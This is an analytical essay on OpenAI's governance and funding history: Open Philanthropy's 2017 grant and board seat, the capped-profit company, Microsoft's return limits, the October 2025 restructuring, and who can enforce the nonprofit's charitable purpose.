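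The individuals who joined in February 2018 come closest to the donors in Hansmann's theory. They included Newell, Tallinn, Jed McCaleb, Michael Seibel, Ashton Eaton and Brianne Theisen-Eaton. They did not get board seats with their gifts, and they arrived three months after Brockman had written in private that "we truly want the b-corp". If they took the nonprofit form at face value, they had the most reason to feel misled. But none joined Musk's lawsuit, and none seems to have explained in public what they expected. Newell, at least, knew Musk well enough to hear about his doubts.

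It is also unknown why Alameda Research gave, or who gave the money that came through Fidelity Charitable, some of which may have been Musk's own rent payments. Musk seems to be the only donor who explained his giving at the trial. Open Philanthropy, which gave almost as much as Musk, published its reasons when it made its grant.

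## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI and its board seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $10 million a year for three years as general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything within its purposes. The grant came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who was to oversee the lab's work on safety and governance with one other director.

OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this broader grant in reply. A grant for a particular safety project would have been easier to check, but OpenAI could have responded by moving the same amount of its own money from safety to building more powerful models, much as Ellman's university did with its financial aid. A director could at least look at OpenAI's whole budget.

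### What Open Philanthropy wanted

Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership. It thought the money would probably do some good by itself but expected most of the benefit to come from having a say in how OpenAI approached safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week for staff meetings and other discussions. He expected to argue for high-quality basic research and, if there was promising work to do, for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). He also wanted OpenAI to study the policy problems that advanced AI might cause.

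Open Philanthropy expected to benefit from the grant too, by learning how the field worked, getting to know leading researchers and becoming better placed to promote its ideas among them. It also hoped that a prominent lab's interest in safety would make the subject more respectable and give young researchers a place to build careers in it.

These aims made the contract-failure problem smaller. Nobody could tell in 2017 whether OpenAI would deliver safe AI, but Open Philanthropy was partly buying access, and Karnofsky would soon know whether the lab was letting him into meetings and whether anyone there listened to him. It was still very hard to judge whether the access made anybody safer.

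Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years, before any renewal. It would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading labs, and how far the two organisations agreed about the risks. Renewal required either that OpenAI look like a significant force for reducing those risks or that Open Philanthropy's involvement be tangibly helping it become one. The second condition is generous, because a lab that was still increasing the risks could meet it as long as it was improving.

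The grant was eight times as large as the one Open Philanthropy recommended for MIRI the same year, and both covered three years. Open Philanthropy expected readers to find this surprising. Its main explanation was that if world-changing AI arrived within about 20 years, a lab at the front of the field would probably have far more influence than a group that only studied the risks.

### How much the nonprofit form counted

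Open Philanthropy mentioned only once that OpenAI was a nonprofit, in a sentence that also gave the year it was founded. Good Ventures, which supplied the money, did the same in its short notice. Neither gave this as a reason for the grant. Open Philanthropy had ranked Google's DeepMind, part of a for-profit company, alongside OpenAI. None of its questions for later reviews concerned whether OpenAI would stay a nonprofit or who would own its discoveries.

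This supports only limited conclusions, because OpenAI's staff reviewed the write-up before Open Philanthropy published it, and Open Philanthropy said it could not communicate all of its thinking about the size of the grant. American foundations can also give to a charity much more easily than to a company, so OpenAI's nonprofit status may have been a precondition that nobody thought worth discussing.

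The terms of the grant are better evidence, and they suggest that Open Philanthropy did not think the ban on distributing profits was enough to keep OpenAI to its mission. Open Philanthropy was large enough to buy monitoring, and it did. It would have had little reason to send its executive director to OpenAI every week if it had expected the ban to be enough.

That is not quite a failure of Hansmann's theory, because the dangers Open Philanthropy described were AI accidents and deliberate misuse, and a rule against paying profits to insiders would not have prevented either. Open Philanthropy may have been content with the rule as a protection against private gain and wanted the board seat for its other concerns.

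The nonprofit form probably also made the seat more valuable. A company's shareholders can replace its directors. OpenAI had no shareholders in 2017, so its board had final authority, and Karnofsky held one of its six votes at the end of that year. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two most suitable labs, but Google did not need $30 million, and it could have overruled DeepMind's whole board even if Karnofsky had joined it.

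The seat could have been worth having for other reasons too. Venture investors value seats even at companies whose shareholders can outvote them, because a director hears about plans early. Most of what Karnofsky intended to do depended more on access and persuasion than on his vote. The constraint may have helped him there as well, because the people he was trying to persuade owned no shares at that point that a cautious decision might make less valuable.

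The seat was less secure than an investor's could have been, because an investor can negotiate a lasting, contractually enforceable right to appoint a director. Open Philanthropy's published terms put Karnofsky on the board but included no right to choose his successor and nothing to stop the other directors from adding members. His vote was one of four just after Musk left in February 2018. By March 2019 it was one of eight, according to Loeber's *#13*, a timeline of OpenAI's board pieced together from tax filings and old web pages. The filings and web pages disagree about one or two names.

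### Friends inside the lab

Open Philanthropy disclosed that its technical advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

These ties could partly substitute for a legal safeguard. Glaeser and Shleifer allowed that people will trust a founder of known character whatever the legal form, and a funder who lives with two of a lab's researchers knows far more about it than one who only reads its papers. If the research was careless, or the leaders said one thing in public and another in the office, Karnofsky had a good chance of hearing about it from sources that ordinary donors lacked.

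But the people he knew best did not run OpenAI. Amodei and Christiano could warn him about a bad decision, but neither had a vote on the board. Open Philanthropy also judged OpenAI's leaders to be "highly value-aligned" with it, though it presumably knew them less well. Trust in particular people is worth less once they leave, and by 2021 both Amodeis had left to start Anthropic.

The ties also made Open Philanthropy's judgment less independent. A donor that can't judge research for itself has to rely on people who can, and some of the best-informed people available worked for OpenAI. They included at least two of the technical advisers Open Philanthropy had largely relied on in deciding that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates. The advisers may well have been right, and Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations.

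### Whether OpenAI was really buying an endorsement

A month after the grant, the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy got the seat by lending OpenAI its reputation. Hoffman, who had previously written that OpenAI made humanity less safe, is not the OpenAI donor Reid Hoffman. The $30 million grant was only 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had announced, so some people thought the seat was cheap. Hoffman reasoned instead that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support for it as a safety project.

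He worried mostly about how people would later interpret the grant. By his count, it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Someone new to the subject might see that the movement's main funder was backing OpenAI, hear no criticism from the other safety groups it funded, and conclude that everyone agreed OpenAI was good for safety.

In the comments, a reader writing as Aceso Under Glass suggested that OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky a board seat for free, but found it easier to turn other organisations away if it appeared to charge for seats. Hoffman thought most of this was probably true, but didn't think it competed with his own explanation. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI's billion dollars was pledged rather than in the bank, so $30 million might be a lot of money to it after all.

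This reader was right, because OpenAI received only a fraction of the billion, and the grant made up a large part of its donations. That undercuts Hoffman's first argument, since OpenAI had good reason to want the money for its own sake. But Hoffman had already answered that if the grant was large enough to matter, Open Philanthropy was materially expanding an organisation that he believed increased the danger from AI. He would have preferred Open Philanthropy to fund safety research of its own.

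Part of his argument still holds after the correction about money. Donors who can't monitor a charity may rely on one who can, much as small shareholders rely on a large one. Open Philanthropy's presence on the board could therefore have reassured people who gave less, or who were deciding whether to work at OpenAI. But Karnofsky had no duty to report to them. A director owes loyalty to the organisation and usually has to keep its discussions confidential, so he could have been deeply worried about OpenAI without other donors knowing. None of the known donors has said that the grant influenced them, and one of Hoffman's readers couldn't think of anybody who had taken it as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety.

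### How long the arrangement lasted

Karnofsky left the board in the autumn of 2021, after about four and a half years, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI did not announce his departure, and the exact date of his resignation is unknown. Loeber found that OpenAI removed his name from its website between October and November. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic later hired him.

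On September 8, 2021, OpenAI (2021) announced that Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, was joining the board. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked her to take over his seat. A reader of the timeline replied that the agreement about the seat had covered only three years, in which case Karnofsky could have recommended Toner but had no power to install her. Karnofsky later described the seat as one that Open Philanthropy got "for a few years", which fits the reader's account better. If that account is correct, he stayed on for more than a year after the agreement ended because the other directors were willing to keep him.

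There is no sign that Open Philanthropy renewed the grant. Donations to OpenAI had almost stopped by 2021, so Open Philanthropy can't have given close to $10 million that year. It also does not appear to have published the in-depth review it had planned. By the time the three-year grant ended, OpenAI had Microsoft's backing, so threatening to withhold another $10 million a year would have given Open Philanthropy little leverage.

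### What can be shown of the seat's effect

Karnofsky defended the grant in a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things and set some important precedents, and that a company in its place would probably have cared less about the risks. He said the grant was largely a way to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he believed this had brought benefits. His overall verdict is garbled in the transcript, but he evidently did not consider the grant one of Open Philanthropy's worse ones.

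He did not name any decision that his presence had changed. Confidentiality may explain this, but it leaves outsiders with little to assess except his own account of his work, which is unlikely to be neutral.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, went further in a comment on *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. He called the grant "quite likely the best" that Open Philanthropy had made, judged by the good that would not have happened without it. He thought the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence and had led it to put more emphasis on alignment, for a fairly small sum. The main downside he could imagine, similar to Hoffman's, was that the grant might have served as an endorsement that drew people from the movement to work at OpenAI, but he guessed that this had probably been good on balance too.

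A critic in the same discussion replied that if the grant had contributed even 0.001 percent to speeding up a dangerous race, it could have done more harm than good. Someone else thought that much acceleration would be well worth accepting if the grant had also made OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment. The critic agreed for those numbers but would instinctively have rejected a 0.1 percent speed-up for the same gain. Nobody had measured any of these quantities, so the verdict depends heavily on guesses. The grant may even have slowed OpenAI's commercial turn a little, since a lab with more donations can wait longer before it needs investors.

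Another participant cited a more concrete example, OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote 20 percent of its existing computing power to alignment over four years. This is poor evidence that the board seat helped, because Karnofsky had left the board nearly two years earlier. Also, as someone pointed out in reply, a fifth of what OpenAI had in 2023 would be a tiny fraction of what it was likely to have by 2027.

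The clearest test came in March 2019, when OpenAI announced the capped-profit company. Karnofsky was on the board, and there is no public sign that he objected, though he may have done so in private. He remained a director for another two and a half years and later spoke well of the lab. Hansmann's theory would predict more resistance from a donor who had lost a protection essential to the gift. But the nonprofit's board still controlled the new company, so Open Philanthropy kept the main thing it had paid for, and Karnofsky's vote now also applied to a business with outside investors.

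A board seat also guarantees less information than a donor might hope. According to the Daily Journal, Toner testified at the 2026 trial that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she was used to the board not being informed about things. Karnofsky had left the board a year before the launch, and his weekly visits may have kept him better informed. If so, the visits mattered more than his formal position, and Open Philanthropy could not pass them on with the seat.

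Christiano, Karnofsky's former housemate, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 and sits on its safety committee. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

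## How OpenAI's limits on private profit were loosened

OpenAI's nonprofit may not pay profits to its directors or to any other private person, and no restructuring has changed that. But since 2019 investors and employees have been able to make money from its research, because the researchers work for a company that the nonprofit controls but only partly owns. OpenAI at first capped these earnings, but in 2025 it removed the caps and gave everyone ordinary shares.

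### Why gifts were not enough

By 2017 OpenAI's founders faced the capital problem Hansmann described. Building artificial general intelligence would "ultimately require large amounts of capital", more than donors would give, according to *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

OpenAI's founders kept looking for donations for a while. In November 2017, Brockman and Sutskever took Musk some ideas for attracting more of them, and in January 2018 Altman was working on a way to raise money without a public offering. By March 2019, OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars in the coming years for computing power, staff and AI supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019). Its donations from 2016 to 2020 totaled only about $133 million, and even the full $1 billion that its backers had announced would not have lasted long. Microsoft alone had committed $13 billion by January 2023, nearly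 100 times as much as all the donors gave.

OpenAI needed this much money because of the way it chose to pursue its mission. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, it wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AI affects society, and that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AI. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of former OpenAI employees, academics and nonprofits, quoted both passages in an open letter opposing the lab's later restructuring. A lab that only wanted to help others could probably have lived on donations, as MIRI did, but donations could not fund a lab that wanted to build the most powerful models.

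### The capped-profit company

A charity can't sell shares, but it can own part of a company that sells them. Since 1998 the Internal Revenue Service has let a charity go into business with private investors if the charity keeps control and the venture serves its charitable purpose. In *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, the law professor Darryll Jones traces this rule to nonprofit hospitals, which pressed for it because they needed capital and increasingly could get it only from private investors.

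OpenAI formed its capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything beyond it would go to the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the directors could hold stakes in the company. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

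The nondistribution constraint applies only to people who control an organisation. Outside investors in OpenAI LP controlled nothing, so paying them did not violate it. Paying insiders is harder to reconcile with the constraint, because some directors could now own a stake, and so could the researchers who made everyday decisions about safety. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, d is the fraction of any saving that a manager can enjoy, and it had just risen for many of the people doing the work. OpenAI intended this, hoping to attract employees with "startup-like equity".

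After its staff and nearly all its intellectual property had moved into the company, the nonprofit still ran educational programmes and did some policy work. Its net assets fell from $30.8 million to $21.3 million during 2020, according to OpenAI's tax return. By the time ChatGPT came out, they were very small compared with the company's.

The 2019 announcement gave the cap for the first investors but not the total that investors and employees had to receive before the nonprofit got the rest. OpenAI's representative in the Musk lawsuit testified that this total was "north of $250 billion". OpenAI had told the public that it wanted most of the value it created to benefit everyone. In money terms, this could happen only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap or told him that OpenAI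 had moved nearly all the nonprofit's assets.

### What Microsoft could take out

In March 2019 OpenAI believed that it could create the most value by working on new technology rather than commercial products. It hoped to work out how to make a return once it had built safe artificial general intelligence. Four months later it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one of its models for a year, during which nobody could open-source it. Microsoft agreed to build OpenAI a supercomputer and became its only cloud provider.

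Microsoft's three main investments each came with a limit on the profits it could take out:

| Date | Invested | Most Microsoft could take out | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 percent a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion before any increase | About 7 |

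OpenAI lowered the cap on investors' returns after the first round, as it had said it would. Jones assumed that the original 100-fold cap also applied to Microsoft, which would have let Microsoft take out $1.3 trillion, and he called the limit "theoretical, at best". Under the terms in the court order, Microsoft's initial limit was about $90 billion, which a successful OpenAI might well have reached.

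The annual increases made the limit much weaker. If they compound, $60 billion becomes about $179 billion in January 2030 and passes $1 trillion in January 2040, more than 100 times what Microsoft invested in that round. A limit that rises this fast mostly controls how soon an investor can take money out and does much less to control the eventual amount.

OpenAI still warned investors, in a notice on the front of its *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), that the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit and that the company might never make one. Altman's draft of the 2019 announcement had likewise described investors who "should never expect a profit". Microsoft can't have taken these warnings too literally, or it would have had little reason to care about annual increases in the amount it could take out.

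### A new purpose for the nonprofit

On April 23, 2020, nine months after selling Microsoft an exclusive licence, OpenAI changed the purpose clause in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The new purpose was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The amendment kept the statement that OpenAI does not exist for anyone's private gain but removed the promise to seek to open-source technology.

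The new clause suited a nonprofit that no longer did the research itself. It also gave the directors more discretion, because almost any plan for a successful AI company can be described as a way to benefit humanity. A donor who funded open research in 2016 would have found fewer commitments in the new clause to hold OpenAI to.

But the broader wording later helped OpenAI's critics. Not For Private Gain used it to argue that OpenAI's purpose is to make sure artificial general intelligence turns out well for everyone, and that building it is only one possible means. The paper argued that OpenAI should stop if building it, or building it first, conflicts with that purpose. This argument would have been harder to make from the 2015 clause, which was about developing and distributing technology.

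### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

In February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman shared plans with Microsoft for another restructuring. One objective was to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". A charity can lose its tax exemption if it serves private interests too much, and that risk presumably grew as investors stood to make more from a business the charity ran. OpenAI could have reduced the risk by offering investors less. Instead, a rule meant to keep charities honest gave it a reason to consider removing the charity from control.

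By 2024, investors were also pressing for a change. Not For Private Gain quoted a court filing in which OpenAI said that investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on terms that would free them from some funding commitments, or let them take their money back with interest, if OpenAI did not simplify its ownership. OpenAI also complained that its rivals could offer employees ordinary shares.

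In December 2024, OpenAI proposed having a public benefit corporation run its business. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and hire staff to do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI explained that its existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". In 2019, OpenAI had advertised that structure as a safeguard.

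In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to act. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets go to private profit. Not For Private Gain published its letter of opposition the same month. Its signatories included the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Lawrence Lessig, and about a dozen former OpenAI employees.

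OpenAI gave up part of the plan on May 5. In a letter to California's attorney general ten days later, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would control the new corporation and be a large shareholder in it. But OpenAI confirmed that it would remove the caps on profit. It said the caps had made sense when it looked as if one AI developer might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

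This explanation has some merit, because a cap matters most if one company captures most of the gains from advanced AI, and competition makes that less likely. But if OpenAI's profits were never going to reach the caps, investors gained nothing from removing them and had no reason to insist on it. Jones suggests that investors reject even limits they will never reach, but OpenAI's investors may also have thought they would reach the caps.

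Not For Private Gain (2025) replied in a second letter that control over a public benefit corporation might be worth less than it sounded. Since 2019, OpenAI's contracts had put the mission ahead of profit. But directors of a public benefit corporation normally have the same duty to balance interests, whether the nonprofit or investors choose them. If the nonprofit fired directors for favouring profit, their replacements would have that same duty and might make the same decisions. The coalition therefore wanted OpenAI to write the mission's priority into the new corporation's certificate of incorporation.

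### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who set conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the earlier structure and the abandoned plan, much as follows:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
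|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the company's directors and can stop a model's release on safety grounds |
| Mission or profit | Mission came first | Directors would balance the two | Mission alone counts on safety and security, and directors balance the two elsewhere |
| Profits above the caps | Went to the nonprofit | No longer reserved for the nonprofit | No caps |
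| Nonprofit's stake | About 2 percent, by a 2023 report | About 9 to 19 percent, from press reports | 26 percent, and a warrant |
| Artificial general intelligence | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | Not reserved | Not reserved |

The Foundation's 26 percent was worth about $130 billion at the time, and Microsoft's 27 percent around $135 billion. A month earlier, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, had announced only that the Foundation's stake would exceed $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*).

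Microsoft benefited from losing its caps. With one annual increase, its three main investments would have entitled it to at most $104 billion in 2025. A claim capped at that amount would not have been worth $135 billion, although the largest of the caps was still rising. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, and this access now covers artificial general intelligence, which the earlier contract excluded, once an independent panel has verified that OpenAI has built it. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

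The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares that only it holds, so it doesn't depend on the size of the Foundation's stake. Under the agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the company can't change its rules in ways that would particularly harm the Foundation as their holder without protections for it. Two thirds of the other shareholders, acting together, can also remove directors, but no more than a third of the board in any year.

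On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This duty is much stronger than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, and it concerns what many of OpenAI's early donors feared most. But it leaves out many other decisions that might affect the mission. Not For Private Gain gives the example of lobbying, where OpenAI could save money by opposing a safety law.

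The nonprofit is still a charity, and nobody can lawfully take its assets for private use. In 2016 it employed the researchers and owned what they discovered. Since 2019 the company has done both. Since 2025 its owners other than the nonprofit have been entitled to 74 percent of any gains, with no limit on the amount.

### What the caps might have been worth

Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received very little unless OpenAI became enormously profitable, and then it would have received almost everything. It now has a fixed share from the start. Whether it gained from the exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays its owners.

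Suppose that the caps added up to exactly $250 billion and did not rise. Leave out the nonprofit's small earlier stake, the warrant, and any new shares that would reduce the 26 percent. The nonprofit would then receive:

| Total that OpenAI pays out to its owners | With the caps | With 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
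| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

If the caps add up to K, the nonprofit gets the same amount under either structure when OpenAI pays out a total of K/0.74. Above that total, the nonprofit would have been better off with the caps.

The 2025 deal valued OpenAI at about $500 billion. Investors paying that price must expect the company to pay out more than $500 billion in the long run, because the money will arrive later. The caps on private profit totaled more than $250 billion, and part of that total was rising by 20 percent a year. If the total had been $250 billion, the nonprofit would have given up more than it got, by the investors' own expectations. If it had been $500 billion, the nonprofit would have been better off keeping the caps only if OpenAI paid out more than about $676 billion. OpenAI hasn't published the details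 needed to determine whether the nonprofit lost out.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit held most of the rights to OpenAI's future profits and gave up the bulk of them for a 26 percent stake in the company. He compares the final deal to persuading a mugger to take half your money instead of all of it. The table suggests that he is right if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders hoped, but that the Foundation made a good bargain if OpenAI is only an ordinary success.

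A warrant restores some of the Foundation's lost claim on very large gains. If OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation will receive additional shares, and the higher the price, the more it will receive. Starting from a valuation of $500 billion, the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion, or even more if it issues new shares in the meantime. OpenAI has not said how many shares the Foundation would receive.

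An early donor who feared that a few people would capture the gains from AI should have cared most about the bottom row of the table. The caps protected the public only if OpenAI made extraordinary profits, which was the case such a donor had in mind. A fixed 26 percent gives the Foundation far more money when profits are lower, but those cases would have worried the donor less.

### The Foundation's money

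*OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Foundation owned about $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares at the end of 2025 and had rights to another $26.8 billion. The New York Times, as quoted by Slashdot, reports that the total has almost certainly grown since, as OpenAI's valuation has risen. Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth therefore depends on OpenAI. EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, unchanged from two months earlier, and that its quarterly results were nearly 20 percent below internal projections.

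The Foundation has given away little of this so far. In 2025 it granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, though it held its new shares for only the last two months of that year. By December 2026 it had approved a further $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The $1 billion is more than seven times what OpenAI received in donations from 2016 to 2020, but less than 1 percent of what the Foundation owns on paper.

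The Foundation plans to spend much more. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that it would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means protecting hospitals, banks, power grids and other institutions from the risks of AI. He gave no deadline. A stock market listing would make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares to pay for this, but Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026.

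### Whether money can replace control

OpenAI presents the result as a success for its donors. When it proposed the restructuring, it promised to multiply what they had given "manyfold", and on paper it has. Taylor argues that the company's growth helps the mission in two ways, because the business pursues the mission directly and the Foundation has more to give away. He also stresses that the Foundation still controls the business.

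This defence is reasonable if the alternative was a small nonprofit lab that ran out of money. Gifts would not have paid for the models OpenAI later built, and without investors the donors might have ended up with some good research papers but no influence over a leading AI company.

In its April letter, written when OpenAI still meant to end the nonprofit's control, Not For Private Gain replied that the nonprofit already had a valuable claim on the company's profits, and that OpenAI was only proposing to exchange this claim for shares. OpenAI had not put a price on the control that the nonprofit would lose. The coalition added that if donors had simply wanted their money to grow for a decade and then go to good causes, they had more direct ways to arrange that.

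The coalition's second reply was that no price would have been enough. OpenAI's purpose is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and no amount of money could buy the nonprofit as much influence over that technology as it already had. The coalition asked readers to imagine that a nonprofit dedicated to the safe development of nuclear technology had controlled the Manhattan Project, and had sold that control to a company in 1943 to pay for other charitable work. Even if that work had been excellent, it would not have served the nonprofit's purpose. The coalition also cited the legal principle that a charity must use gifts for the purposes they were given for, so it can't simply spend a donation for safe AI on health care.

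I think the second reply was decisive against the December 2024 plan, which would have given the nonprofit no more power than any other minority shareholder.

It has less force against the final deal, because the Foundation kept its power to appoint directors and to stop the release of a dangerous model. In November 2025, the coalition still considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's mission, but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

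The coalition also worried about how the Foundation would use its new position. Some research that an AI resilience programme ought to fund might reveal dangers in OpenAI's models and cost the company money. The warrant could create a similar conflict for the people who decide whether a model is safe to release, because it pays only if OpenAI grows very fast. The directors can't keep any of the Foundation's gains, but they could sincerely believe that a richer Foundation would do more good, and so approve a release that they would have stopped if the charity had owned nothing.

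## Who could hold OpenAI to its promise: directors, attorneys general and donors

OpenAI's nonprofit has always had a legal duty to use its assets for its charitable purpose. That duty reassures donors only if someone is able and willing to enforce it. The directors could overrule or dismiss the managers, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could go to court on the public's behalf, and a donor could try to sue. All of them acted between 2023 and 2026, and the attorneys general achieved the most.

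### The board's dismissal of Sam Altman

The directors had the most direct power. The nonprofit has no shareholders, and in 2023 its board controlled the capped-profit company, so the directors could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion, had no vote.

On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his ability to lead OpenAI. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had raised employees' concerns about how he handled safety and commercial products, along with allegations of lying and abusive behaviour. Brockman resigned the same day. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned on November 22, after negotiations that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, helped mediate. Three of the four directors who had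 removed him left the board.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI's value lay mostly in its researchers, and if they had all left, the board would have controlled very little. Weiss's cash-starved board gives in for much the same reason, releasing a product without its safety feature because closing down would be worse.

There is no sign that the directors acted for money, so the nondistribution constraint may have restrained them. It did not bind the employees, who had held stakes in the company since 2019 that would have lost much of their value if it had broken up. In 2016, by contrast, a board that dismissed OpenAI's chief executive would have faced researchers who owned no part of the lab.

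This was only one episode, though, and money may not explain it. The directors told the staff little about their reasons, and many employees may have trusted Altman more than they trusted the board. A board with a clearer case might have won.

A director can also sue over a breach of a charitable trust under section 5142 of California's Corporations Code. A donor with a board seat therefore had a right to sue that an ordinary donor lacked. The section doesn't list former directors, as OpenAI pointed out in its motion for summary judgment, so Musk lost this right when he resigned in February 2018, a year before OpenAI announced the capped-profit company. Karnofsky had it until he left in 2021. OpenAI also argued that the section doesn't cover charities incorporated outside California, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers disagreed.

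### The attorneys general

State attorneys general traditionally enforce a charity's purpose on behalf of its beneficiaries, who are usually too numerous and loosely defined to sue for themselves. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. An attorney general can demand documents, ask a court to block a transaction or seek the removal of directors. Delaware's attorney general had authority over OpenAI because the nonprofit incorporated there, and California's had authority because the nonprofit operates and keeps its assets there.

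Neither attorney general is known to have objected when OpenAI set up the capped-profit company in 2019 or rewrote the nonprofit's purpose in 2020. OpenAI's December 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control gave them a chance to intervene. OpenAI could hardly complete such a large restructuring while both were threatening to sue, so the attorneys general could bargain without going to court.

The October 2025 terms included several protections that a donor worried about safety might have asked for. The nonprofit kept its power to appoint the company's directors and to stop a model's release, and the directors may consider only the mission when deciding matters of safety and security. The nonprofit's stake has since fallen from 26 percent to about 22.5 percent, presumably because the company has issued new shares, but the nonprofit has kept its power over the board through a special class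 of shares.

The attorneys general did less to protect the nonprofit's claim on profits, since they let OpenAI remove the caps. They may have thought that control mattered more than money, or that a 26 percent stake was a fair exchange. They may also have had reasons not to push hard. OpenAI is a large employer in California, and Delaware earns a good deal from companies that incorporate there.

Donors were not parties to these terms. If the company's directors put revenue ahead of safety, an early donor would have to persuade an attorney general to act. California's attorney general can also let a private person sue in the attorney general's name, an arrangement known as relator status. Musk had already applied for it, and the attorney general turned him down.

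### Why donors usually can't sue

Under the traditional rule, a person who gives property to charity has no more right to police its use than any other member of the public. The rule protects charities from donors who change their minds or want to control the charity from outside. It also fits the tax deduction, which donors get because they have given up the money.

Attorneys general have many other duties, and may not notice or care that a charity has drifted from its purpose. Brian Galle found that overheads and pay are lower at charities whose donors can sue, which suggests that the extra scrutiny from donors does some good.

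Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state began to relax this rule that year, when its Supreme Court, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, let some trustees of a college sue the others, who planned to turn it from osteopathy to conventional medicine. The court thought it impractical to leave all enforcement to one official. It allowed suits by people with a "special interest" in a trust, such as its trustees, but not by the general public, who might harass charities with lawsuits. Justice Roger Traynor added that donors who direct their gifts to particular charitable purposes also have an interest, though the decision did not depend on this.

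A donor won the right to sue in 2005, in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*. The donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery whose holder would do basic scientific research. If UCLA didn't meet the conditions, the money was to go to another medical school in the University of California. UCLA took the gift but, according to the donor, never appointed anyone qualified. The court rejected UCLA's argument that only the attorney general could sue.

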